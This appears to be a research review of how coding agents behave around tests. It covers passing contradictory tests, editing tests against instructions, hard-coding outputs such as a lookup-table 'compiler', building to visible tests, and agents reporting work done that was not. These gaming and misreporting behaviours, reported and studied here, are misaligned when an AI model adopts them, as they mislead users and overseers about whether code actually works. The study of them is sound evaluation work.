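When told to reproduce a bug (run the program to see whether the bug occurs) and then fix it, Sonnet 4.6 recognised in 79.5% of runs that the bug was already fixed, but left the code alone in only 65.5%. In at least 14% of runs, it recognised this and edited the code anyway. Permission to leave the code unchanged hardly affected how often it recognised the fix (81.0%), but greatly reduced the editing. More reasoning made little difference for GPT-5.4 mini, which left the code alone in 61.5% of runs at the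 lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at the highest, well within the margin of error.

Permission to change nothing also made models more likely to leave broken code alone. Gloaguen and colleagues repeated the test on 150 tasks to which they had applied an incorrect fix from a weaker model, so the code needed repair. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 made no change in 70.7% of runs and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With permission to change nothing, these rates rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. Sonnet 4.6 resolved 8.7% of these tasks, compared with 27.3% of the same tasks without the incorrect fix. A model can therefore score well on leaving correct code alone because it is generally reluctant to edit.

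### Tests that contradict the specification

FixedBench agents could find out the truth by running the program. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed that way out by making the tests themselves conflict with the task. They started with 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repository tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in two ways:

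- In the one-off version, a single expected value changes. One problem asks how many integers in a range meet certain conditions. For one range the answer is 2, and the altered test expects 3.
- In the conflicting version, the original test stays and a second test demands a different result for the same input, so that one expects f(2) to be 4 and the other expects it to be 5.

For the repository tasks, the researchers ran the altered tests on the project's real fix and on the unchanged code, and discarded any version of the tests that either passed. They couldn't do this for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions. The models could read and edit the tests, but the researchers instructed them not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. The models had up to ten submissions and received a report of the failures after each.

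Zhong and colleagues count every pass as a departure from the specification. This is hard to dispute in the conflicting version, because no program that behaves consistently can satisfy both tests. In the one-off version, their check shows only that the project's own fix fails, and the OpenAI audit suggests that some of these task descriptions allow more than one reading.

In one of their examples, the task was to replace two deprecated setting names, `db` and `passwd`, in the database code of Django, a web framework. The altered test required the old name to take priority when both old and new were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the code that way and justified it as backward compatibility. A model looking for violations accepted this explanation. The researchers say they can't tell whether Opus 4.1 devised an excuse or misunderstood the task.

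GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repository tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. On the conflicting version of the same tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Models passed far fewer of the LiveCodeBench problems. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off version, perhaps because the problem statements are more precise and their standard set-up gave the model no tools. All of these models date from 2025, so the rates are a weak guide to current models.

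The wording of the instructions had a large effect on the short problems. On the conflicting version of LiveCodeBench, the researchers compared four prompts, all of which forbade changing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 each passed more than 85% both when told to follow the specification and pass all tests, and when asked only for a program that followed the specification. When told to stop if a test was wrong, GPT-5 passed 1% and o3 passed 33%. The wording mattered much less on the repository tasks, where GPT-5 passed 66% with a looser prompt and 54% with the strict one, and Opus 4.1 passed 55% and 50%.

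Limiting access to the tests also helped. Hiding them reduced the pass rate on the conflicting tasks to almost zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and was particularly effective with Opus 4.1, which passed mainly by editing the tests. Allowing several submissions had a smaller, opposite effect. Averaged over all the models, it raised the score on the original tasks from 80% to 83% and the pass rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

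On the repository tasks, two OpenAI models also passed far less often when they had a way to stop, even with the tests visible. In the main experiment, the harness kept reporting failures until the model passed or ran out of turns. When models could instead end the task by submitting a request for human help, the pass rate on the conflicting version fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. Opus 4.1's pass rate changed much less.

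### Trust, obedience or score-seeking

A model may pass a wrong test for different reasons. It may treat the test as evidence that it misread the specification. It may judge the test to be wrong but treat passing it as the user's instruction. Or it may treat passing as success, regardless of what the user wants. In all three cases the model follows the test over the specification, but better evidence about whether the test is correct would help only in the first case, and clearer instructions would help mainly in the second.

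Several observations could separate these explanations. Suppose that the model changes `second_largest` so that it returns 5 for [5, 5, 3].

| Observation | Trust in the test | Obedience | Score-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked separately for the right answer | Says 5 | Says 3 | Says 3 |
| A second test expects 3 | Cannot believe both | Still tries to pass both | Still tries to pass both |
| The user says that the specification takes priority | May still return 5 | Returns 3 | Still returns 5 |
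| The user asks for a pass, but the test won't count towards the result | Returns 5 | Returns 5 | Has no reason to return 5 |

The change is also evidence of whether the model accepts the test as correct. A model that does would normally delete `set`. A special case for [5, 5, 3] suggests that the model has kept its original reading and added the case only to pass the test. Editing the test to expect 3 is a clear sign that the model doesn't accept it as correct.

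By these standards, trust explains few of the passes in *ImpossibleBench*. It can't explain why models pass contradictory tests, and o3 passed more of those (49%) than of the one-off tests (39%), where trust was possible. On the one-off repository tasks, OpenAI's models mostly wrote special cases for the tested input, while the Claude models mostly edited the tests, which is further evidence against trust as the explanation. The models also passed the altered version more often when the original task was easy, so inability to work out the right answer is unlikely to be the main cause.

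Models sometimes say that they don't believe the test. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* tested four models in 24 scenarios and found that agents facing an impossible task often passed the tests by illegitimate means, even when the prompt prohibited it. They often acknowledged that they were being dishonest to avoid failure. Llama 4 Maverick rarely did this, so the behaviour isn't inevitable.

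Such statements are good evidence that a model does not trust the test, but their absence shows little. A plausible explanation can hide what the model was trying to do, as in the Django case. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read the records of passes on the altered repository tasks, and the models flagged only 42% to 65% of those passes.

Trust is a better explanation than obedience for what GPT-4o did on HumanEval/135, because it changed its interpretation of the problem and not just its answer for one input. The feedback gave it an expected value, and only the specification contradicted that value in the conversation. Obedience may also have contributed, because the harness asked for a repair after each failure.

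Obedience is harder to distinguish from score-seeking. GPT-5 and o3 passed over 85% of the contradictory short problems even without an instruction to pass the tests, which seems to count against obedience. But the harness reported each failure and waited for another program, which could reasonably be interpreted as a request to keep trying. On the repository tasks, GPT-5 still passed more than half of the contradictory tests when the instructions told it to stop, which looks more like score-seeking. However, its pass rate fell steeply when it could ask for human help, which complicates the score-seeking explanation. That option made it clearer that the user wanted the model to stop, and it may also have looked like another way to succeed.

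The results for the 2026 agents in FixedBench are ambiguous in the same way. Sonnet 4.6 often edited code after recognising that the bug was already fixed, so belief in the bug report doesn't explain those edits. It edited less often when the instructions said to make no change if the bug was absent. This pattern is consistent with a model that tries to do what the user asks, but also with one that has learned from training that a completed task usually includes a code change.

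An experiment could separate following the user's instructions from optimizing for the score by making the two conflict. The user would ask the model to stop and report any contradictory test, but the model would also be told that the harness counts every report as a failed task. A model following the user's instructions would still report the contradiction, while one optimizing for the score would continue until the tests passed.

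## When passing tests end the checking too soon

A wrong program can pass a suite in which every test is correct. For example, the version of `second_largest` without `set` passes when no test repeats the largest value. A model that then submits the program may have trusted the tests too much, but it may also have followed its instructions or had no sign that anything was missing.

### Measuring what a pass leaves out

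The usual measure compares two sets of tests on the same program:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Suppose the version without `set` passes all four visible tests, none of which repeats the largest value, but only six of ten hidden tests. The 40-point gap shows how far the visible tests overstate the program's quality, if the hidden tests require nothing beyond the specification. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes one way to check this. Three models from different developers read each specification alongside its hidden tests and judged whether a competent engineer could pass them. All three approved only 74.6% of the specifications in the first round, so without this step, failures caused by a vague specification could easily be blamed on the model.

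The gap between visible and hidden test scores doesn't show how the visible tests affected the model, which might have written the same program without them. To measure their effect, an experimenter has to run the same task with and without access to the tests and change nothing else. The experimenter should also record which checks the model runs unprompted, because a lower hidden score alone can't show that the model skipped other checks because the visible tests passed.

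### False passes among accepted repairs

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how often the tests in SWE-bench Verified accept wrong programs. They ran stronger tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

GPT-5 wrote the new tests in two stages. It first wrote tests for code that the official fix affects but the existing tests never run. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and added tests to reject them. Most of the improvement over GPT-5's initial tests came from these wrong patches, because a test can run a faulty line without checking what the line does. In one task, Django has to convert a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original test used a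 password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

These figures also give a rough false-pass rate, the share of wrong attempts that pass the tests. Thirty agents each attempted 500 tasks, making 15,000 attempts, of which 3,959 failed the original tests. If all of those were wrong, there were 6,143 wrong attempts in total, and 2,184 of them (36%) passed the original tests. The true rate would be higher if some of the failed attempts were correct, as OpenAI's audit of the benchmark suggests. On these numbers, about 20% of the attempts that passed the original tests were wrong.

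The stronger tests can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where the new tests required details specific to the official fix. They corrected those tests before arriving at the count of 2,184, and excluding the 53 tasks lowers it to 1,683. An earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark rejected only 105 of these patches, so the count depends heavily on how thoroughly the patches are tested, and more false passes may remain.

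Yu and colleagues suggest that training on test results encourages models to write shallow solutions. They sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error and found wrong logic in 47% and incomplete fixes in 35% (their conference slides give 46% and 29%), but ordinary misunderstanding would produce the same errors. The agents never saw the benchmark's tests while they worked, so *SWE-ABS* measures how weak the verifier is and can't show that any agent stopped because its patch passed.

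### Gaps in larger programs

In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents could see some of the tests. The benchmark's 30 tasks range from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). Each visible test covers one feature, while the hidden tests combine features, as the specification says real users will. For a database, the visible tests separately check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, but a hidden test may need all three in one query. The reference solutions pass every test in both sets.

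The agents, which used GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models, passed nearly all the visible tests. Their scores on the hidden tests varied widely, and weaker models had larger gaps between visible and hidden scores. The gap also grew with the size of the reference solution. At the 90th percentile, it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code (the abstract gives 28), or about 50 points from the JSON parser to the kernel. But the fit is loose, with an R² of 0.21, so size is a poor predictor of the gap in any one run.

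In the usual failure, features worked separately but not together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate.

They also report a stranger case, in which Codex was supposed to write a C compiler. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Deliberate exploits like this were rare, and the model wasn't solely responsible for the result. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search program that managed the attempts chose the lookup table because it scored higher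 on the visible tests.

A program can pass a larger share of visible tests than hidden ones without reward hacking (raising a score without doing the intended work). Zhao and colleagues count any such gap as reward hacking, but one of their own case studies is a counterexample. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a different C compiler under human supervision, using a separate suite of more than 900 programs. On *SpecBench*, that compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nobody had used the visible tests to develop it, so exploiting them can't explain the gap. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, a requirement that its own suite never tested.

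Adding tests of combined features to the visible set had mixed results. The gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, although some of that drop may have occurred only because harder tests can lower the visible score. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several tasks it barely changed. The database agents seem to have been capable of more than the original tests required, while on other tasks the agents probably couldn't do the work. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) reported a similar result for building whole code repositories from a written description. Revealing every test improved scores substantially, but they stayed below 60%.

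### Changing only access to the tests

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the tests. They asked GitHub's Copilot CLI, a commercial coding agent, to rebuild an interactive data table from one web framework, React, in another, Angular. The result had to be a library that other programmers could use in their own applications. The original table served as the specification, so the agent could settle any question about behaviour by reading or running it.

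The agent ran with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, three times in each of three conditions:

- With no tests, the instructions said to verify the work against the original and finish when it was complete and correct.
- With tests and a caution, the agent could run 222 browser tests and see their names and results, but not their code. The instructions called the tests "a development aid, not as the goal".
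- With tests and no caution, the instructions left out that phrase and some other guidance. They told the agent to finish once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

All 18 runs used the same task description, byte for byte, and the same software versions and nearly empty starting folder. Only the instruction file and the resources it described differed.

Browser tests can't run on a library alone, so they need a demo, a small application that displays the table. Ma and colleagues therefore examined whether each demo used the library for four functions: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and keyboard navigation. In some runs the demo had its own copy of a function that the library also contained, and in others the library lacked the function. The table below counts both as failures, out of 12 for each row (four functions in three runs).

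| Access to tests | Model | Tests passed, of 222 | Functions unused or missing, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165 to 189 | 0 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148 to 173 | 0 |
| Tests with caution | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 | 0 |
| Tests with caution | GPT-5.5 | 161, 221 and 222 | 6 |
| Tests, no caution | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 | 4 |
| Tests, no caution | GPT-5.5 | 221 to 222 | 10 |

To confirm the audit, Ma and colleagues disabled library functions and reran the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed with the library's column resizing disabled. The same change to a Claude library made 12 of the 29 fail. Both projects had originally scored 222.

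The agents built real libraries with many faults when they worked without the tests. When they had the tests, they fixed nearly every fault the tests could detect, but often did so in the demo, where other programmers couldn't reuse the work. In one run, GPT-5.5 produced a single 1,758-line file and no library, then reported that it had implemented the reusable components and that 222 tests had passed.

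The agents also did less testing of their own when they had access to the tests. In each of the six runs without access, they wrote between one and 11 files of unit tests, which check small pieces of code. In the 12 runs with access, they wrote none. Claude still worked longer with the tests, taking 65 to 221 minutes compared with 17 to 27 without them, and ran the suite between 35 and 114 times.

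The comparison has two weaknesses. Agents with access to the tests also received a working demo of the original, and had to build their own demo to run the tests. Agents without access built none, so Ma and colleagues wrote demos for those six libraries and connected them to the library functions. The zeros in the first two rows are therefore partly due to the method. Having to build a demo may have led agents to put code there instead of in the library, even if they gave no special weight to passing the tests. The comparison also covers only one task, with three runs per condition, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

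Two runs come closest to showing an agent skipping a check it could have made. In one, Claude didn't have the browser tests, but it had internet access and could install software. It considered trying its table in an automated browser, then decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic". Its library failed 33 of the 222 browser tests. In the other run, GPT-5.5 had the browser tests and read their help page once, but never ran them. Its library passed 161 of them. Unlike Claude, it didn't give passing tests as a reason to stop.

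### Agents that keep working after a pass

Many agents keep working after the tests first pass. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) recorded about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified and used hidden tests to score the patches as each run progressed. In a simple harness, Qwen3.6-27B ran an average of 18 more commands after the project's tests first passed. These were mostly further tests, new test scripts and tidying up, and they accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. In 80% to 87% of the runs, the model then submitted the patch it already had.

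When the researchers asked Qwen3.6 whether to submit a patch that had just passed the visible tests for the first time, they got a yes in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. Hidden tests did fail in about 30% of the runs where visible tests had passed, but the extra work rarely found those faults. Submitting a patch once it had passed twice without changes cut the cost by 23% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point in a repeat experiment. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, changes made after a pass broke more patches than they repaired.

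A model can run many checks after a pass and still stop checking too soon if the new checks only repeat what the old ones tested. For `second_largest`, ten more lists without repeated values would all pass without exposing the missing `set`, though a count of the commands run would suggest that the model was careful. Yang, Xue and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could and tested no leading commercial model, so current products may do a different amount of extra work.

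### Belief, instructions and missing information

A model may submit a wrong program after it passes tests because the model overestimates the chance that the program is right. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that models overrated patches written by agents built on the same model, for 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its agent's patches an average 73% chance of success, but only 35% succeeded. The figures were 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, whose average estimate was 99% before its agent had written anything. The models judging the patches could read the code but couldn't run tests, so passing tests had not raised their estimates.

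To measure how much a pass raises a model's confidence, an experimenter would have to ask the model how likely the code is to be correct before and after the pass, and vary the tests. Incorrect code will often pass a single test on [5, 3, 1], so passing it should raise the estimate less than passing 50 varied tests. A model that raises its estimate equally in both cases isn't accounting for how thorough the tests were. The experimenter should also ask what the model thinks the tests covered, because a model can know this and still misjudge the code. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) found in a study of 13 tasks that models could report the results of a check correctly and still reach the wrong verdict.

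An agent's final report is weaker evidence of what it believes than an estimate is, because the agent may write a confident summary just because that is the expected way to finish. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found 56 claims in which agents treated an intermediate result as proof that something worked. In another case, an agent had to add dropdown menus to a web page. The project built successfully and the agent reported that all changes were in place, but two controls still used text boxes.

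Instructions can also lead a model to aim for passing tests, whatever it believes. In *SpecBench*, the search explicitly targeted the visible score, so a high visible score with a low hidden one is almost no evidence of what the model believed. *Building to the Test* provides better evidence from runs with and without a caution. Claude kept every function in the library with the caution and bypassed or omitted four of 12 without it, although the instructions differed in other ways too. GPT-5.5 often built to the tests despite the caution. In one run without it, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests that it knew the tests covered less than the task. Instructions to stop can also have little effect. When Yang, Xue and colleagues told Qwen3.6 to submit once the relevant tests passed, the cost fell by only 8.4%.

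The remaining possibility is that the model couldn't tell what was missing. This is plausible when a requirement is hard to infer and no visible test mentions it, but models also miss requirements that are clearly stated. *FeatureArc* found that only 52.7% of stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests. In a sample of 60 stages, the specifications explicitly stated 34 of the requirements that the agents' programs failed first. Those agents had the information they needed, though they may have overlooked it.

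*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) describes a similar failure in business software. The software returned errors for badly formed code but not for breaches of company policy, and agents using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always reported success. One task allowed orders only from American suppliers. The agent chose suppliers with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names, although the database recorded each supplier's country. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that training on code has taught models to treat a program that runs as a finished task. They didn't test this, and carelessness would explain the supplier error equally well.

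A model that passes weak tests with a wrong program has trusted them blindly only if it also skipped a suitable check that was available. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) puts agents that declare a task done without running an available, substantive check in a separate category from agents whose own check misled them. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts a check only if the agent gathers outside evidence after the program exists, so a remark that the code looks correct doesn't qualify. By these standards, Claude skipped a check when it decided not to open a browser. It had run other tests, but not the one that would have exercised the table as a user does.

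A direct experiment would give a model a faulty program that passes its visible tests, and an easy way to expose the fault, such as a reference program it can run on any input. The instructions would ask for a correct program without mentioning passing tests. The model would see the test results in one condition but not in the other. If it runs the reference program less often after seeing that the tests passed, the result has led it to skip a check it could have run. Asking the model at the same point in both conditions how likely the program is to be correct would show whether seeing the pass also raised its confidence.

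## Checks that repeat the model's own mistake

A model that overlooks the word "distinct" in the specification for `second_largest` can repeat that mistake in every test it writes. Its program may then pass them all, but this isn't evidence that the model read the specification correctly.

An independent check can give a different result from the feedback because the two have different sources of error. Suppose a program is right with probability 0.7, right programs always pass, and each of two checks passes 20% of wrong programs. Passing one check raises the probability that the program is right to 0.92. If the two checks make unrelated errors, only 4% of wrong programs pass both, and passing the second check raises the probability to 0.98. If they miss the same wrong programs, the probability stays at 0.92, even if all the tests in the second check are new.

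### Why more tests may add little

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* gives an approximate formula for how many independent tests a set of n overlapping tests is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between tests in whether they expose an error. As n grows, the effective number of tests approaches 1/ρ. If each test has a 10% chance of exposing a fault and ρ is 0.1, ten tests find it about 43% of the time and 50 tests about 59%. Adding more tests can't raise this above about 65%, whereas 50 independent tests would find the fault more than 99% of the time.

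In the paper's experiments, detection levelled off in this way even when a correct reference program supplied the expected values, so the choice of inputs alone can make tests overlap. When models also wrote the expected values, their solutions passed these tests easily but did substantially worse on official contest tests.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) adapts conditions for verifier independence from a standard for critical software. The verifier should not see the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, and it may use a different model. The builder should not be able to configure or stop the verifier, and the verifier should gain nothing from the builder's success. Separate work doesn't guarantee independent errors, however. The paper cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately developed versions of a program failed in correlated ways.

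### Expected values copied from the program

A test depends most completely on the program when the program supplies the expected value. A model could run its faulty `second_largest` on [5, 5, 3], get 5, and write a test that expects 5. Some older test generators work this way, and *DeCon* (2025) points out that their tests can never find logical bugs. These tests can still detect later changes in behaviour.

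A test needs a correct expected value as well as a good input. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models inputs that triggered known faults and an explicit description of the intended behaviour, but their test suites still detected at most about 30% of the faults. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined the wrong tests that GPT-4 wrote from task descriptions and found that the mistake was in the expected value in 99.3% of them.

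### Tests written after the code

A model can also repeat a program's mistake in its tests after reading the program. Huang and colleagues asked 11 models to write tests for short programming problems, and counted a test as valid if a correct program passed it. When the prompt contained only the task description, about 72% of the tests were valid. Adding correct code raised this to 73.9%, while adding incorrect code lowered it to 47.1%. On 41 examples from real projects, where the models saw only code, their tests found 13.5% of the bugs when the models had read the corrected version and 7.1% when they had read the faulty one.

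These models date from 2024 or earlier, but Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found a similar effect in newer ones, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They collected faulty programs that models had written for three benchmarks, excluded any that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, and kept the program for each task that failed the fewest. A new test counted as detecting the fault only if the faulty program failed it and the reference program passed.

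Showing the models the faulty program along with the task description lowered the detection rate by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. Then removing the description lowered the rate by only another 1.9 points on average, and the change was not statistically significant for any model.

The researchers also imitated an ordinary coding session. They asked for a program, inserted the faulty one as the model's reply, and asked for tests in the same conversation. These tests detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests that the same models wrote in a new conversation from the description alone. Both rates are low partly because the researchers had selected faults that were hard to expose.

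When the prompt included the code, results were worse than with the description alone, even when the models reasoned step by step or did a round of self-verification. Self-verification led Claude Haiku 4.5 to write 7,789 tests, up from 4,374, but they detected fewer faults. Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, was nearly the same in both cases.

The expected values are the most likely cause, although Konstantinou and colleagues didn't check them directly. In many cases, tests generated from the description alone triggered the faulty behaviour less often than tests generated with the code, but detected it more often. On one benchmark, leaving out the code still helped even with vaguer descriptions.

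In the older study, Huang and colleagues found that a model's own incorrect code misled it less than incorrect code from elsewhere. The gap in test validity between correct and incorrect code was 8.5 points for the model's own code and 17.1 points for other code. A model's own mistakes may do less damage than these experiments suggest, but the 8.5-point gap is still a reason to write the tests first. They also found no strong relationship between a model's coding ability and how easily faulty code misleads it.

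### The same model in a new conversation

A new conversation removes the code and the reasoning behind it, but keeps the same model. Sion and April tested whether this is enough to stop the model from repeating its own mistakes when it writes tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services and wrote tests for them. A second copy of the model, in a new conversation, wrote tests from the specification, then read the program and added more. The researchers measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests detected.

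The builder's tests detected 85.1% of the faults on average, and the second copy's tests detected 95.4%. The second copy's tests did better on 11 faults, the builder's did better on one, and 34 showed no difference. In one service, a payment key had to belong to a user rather than a login session. The builder implemented this correctly but never tested it. Some of the second copy's advantage may have come from extra work, because it also received altered programs that its first tests had missed. However, tests from a verifier that never saw the code detected 90.6% of the faults.

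Replacing the second copy with GPT-5.5 brought the rate back down to 85.1%, so a model from a different developer isn't automatically a better check. The result doesn't show that using a different model is useless, because GPT-5.5 may just have been worse at this task.

All the programs Sonnet 5.5 built were correct, so the study couldn't test whether a new conversation prevents a shared misreading. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* is more relevant. It had models write tests from the specification alone, then ran those tests on wrong programs for the same request. Claude Fable 5's test suites rejected only 13% of the wrong programs, while GLM-5.2's rejected 84%. Writing tests without seeing the code evidently doesn't guarantee that they will catch the mistake.

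The suites also rejected many correct programs. A correct program written by people passed only 56% of Fable 5's suites and 42% of GLM-5.2's. On these figures, failing one of Fable 5's suites would be evidence that a program is correct, because correct programs failed more often than wrong ones. The comparison is rough, since the 13% comes from only seven repositories and about a tenth of the suites couldn't run. But it illustrates that an independent check also has to be accurate.

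### A false premise shared by the program and its tests

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Trap*, created a shared mistake deliberately. They took problems from three benchmarks and gave each problem three versions of its prompt:

- The original version was unchanged.
- The control version had an extra sentence that was true but irrelevant.
- The false-premise version had an extra sentence that was untrue. On HumanEval+ and MBPP, it said that the input list was already in ascending order. On LiveCodeBench, it said that inputs had a size of at most 100.

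The hidden tests stayed the same, so they still included unsorted lists. Given the premise that lists arrive in ascending order, a model writing `second_largest` might remove duplicates and take the second-to-last value without sorting. That works for [3, 5, 5] but returns 5 instead of 3 for [5, 5, 3]. Tests written under the same premise would tend to include the first list and leave out the second.

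For each prompt, a model wrote 64 candidate programs. A verifier, also a language model, wrote tests from the same version of the prompt, and the system selected the candidate that passed the largest share of them. The researchers ran the hidden tests only after this selection. Trap@64 is the share of tasks where at least one of the 64 candidates is correct but the system selects a wrong one.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+:

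| Percentage of tasks | Original prompt | False premise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate correct | 83.65 | 69.44 | −14.21 |
| Selected candidate correct | 85.81 | 72.00 | −13.81 |
| At least one correct candidate | 90.54 | 84.00 | −6.54 |
| Trap@64 | 4.73 | 12.00 | +7.27 |

With the false premise, 84.00% of tasks had a correct candidate, but the system selected one in only 72.00%. Of the 13.81-point fall in selected correctness, 6.54 points came from tasks where the model no longer produced any correct program, and 7.27 points came from more failures to select a correct program that was there. When a correct candidate existed, the system chose one 95% of the time with the original prompt and 86% with the false premise.

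Even then, the program selected by the generated tests was correct slightly more often than the first candidate. The Trap@64 percentages match small counts, 7 of 148 tasks and 18 of 150, but the direction was the same in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, selected correctness fell by 8.43 points and Trap@64 rose by 4.31.

The models were old and mostly small. Four were versions or relatives of open coding models from 2023 and 2024, with 6.7 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth was GPT-4o-mini. A current model might detect that the premise conflicts with an example in the problem. Within the Qwen2.5-Coder family, Trap@64 on MBPP rose by 14.0 points for the smallest model and 6.0 for the largest, so the effect shrank with size but did not disappear.

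### How the premise reached the tests

He and colleagues counted how many of the verifier's list inputs were unsorted and could therefore show that the premise was false. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, the share fell from 40.6% with the original prompt to 21.8% with the false premise. It was 41.8% when the prompt included an irrelevant sentence instead, so the extra text alone didn't cause the drop.

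One example, HumanEval/110, asks whether exchanging numbers between two lists can make every number in the first list even. The system chose a program that assumed every number after the first even one in the second list was also even. The verifier's tests contained no mixed list that would break this assumption. Another of the 64 programs checked every number and did better on the hidden tests.

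The verifier may have been following its instructions, which told it to stay within the input constraints in the prompt. The false sentence looked like one of those constraints. A program that relied on sorted input also met the specification the model received. The experiment is therefore a good test of what happens when a program and its tests share a mistake, but it doesn't show how often models misread accurate specifications.

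To isolate the verifier's effect, the researchers kept the candidates that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had written under the false premise and removed the premise only from the verifier's prompt. Trap@64 fell by 2.86 points when the 7B model wrote the tests, 7.86 points with the 32B model and 4.29 points with GPT-4o-mini. Since the candidates were the same, the improvement came from the tests. Increasing the number of tests from five to 30 without removing the premise left Trap@64 unchanged on HumanEval+ and lowered it by 2.59 points on MBPP.

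### What the mitigations recovered

He and colleagues then tried to recover the correct candidates. Some methods added more tests or programs but still used the original verifier to make the final choice. The others used another source of evidence. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on HumanEval+, where 89.86% of tasks had at least one correct candidate.

| Method | Selected program correct | Change |
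|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 77.03% | none |
| More tests from the same verifier | 78.00% | +0.97 |
| More candidates, same verifier | 76.67% | −0.36 |
| New candidates written to avoid assumptions, same verifier | 77.70% | +0.67 |
| Preference for the new candidates when scores are close | 81.08% | +4.05 |
| An audit of each program's assumptions, combined with its test score | 81.76% | +4.73 |
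| Several audits from different perspectives | 82.43% | +5.40 |

The three most successful methods applied only to tasks that a simple statistical model had flagged as risky from the pattern of test scores. For those tasks, the code-generating model wrote new programs with instructions not to rely on convenient assumptions. In the audit, GPT-4o-mini read each program for unjustified assumptions without running further tests.

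Adding the new candidates while keeping the original verifier helped very little, because the verifier rarely chose them. This suggests that the evidence used for selection was a bottleneck. The gains were smaller on MBPP (about 3 points) and LiveCodeBench (0 to 1.36 points).

These figures probably overstate what a user would gain. He and colleagues report favourable settings from the ranges they tried, and 5.40 points is only about eight tasks. More importantly, the model wrote the new candidates from the original prompt, without the planted sentence. A user who didn't know the sentence was false couldn't remove it. When the auditor was given the false premise, the gain was still 3.38 points, compared with 4.05 for an otherwise identical auditor that wasn't, but it was choosing from candidates that included programs written without the premise.

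### When agents write more or fewer tests

If an agent's tests often repeat its own assumptions, changing how many it writes may make little difference to the final program. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Under the standard instructions, GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Because these are different models, the paper also compared each of four models with itself under changed instructions.

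| Model | New instruction | Tasks where test writing changed as instructed | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new test files | 93.2% | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new test files | 36.8% | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 68.0% | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 74.6% | 300 | 291 |

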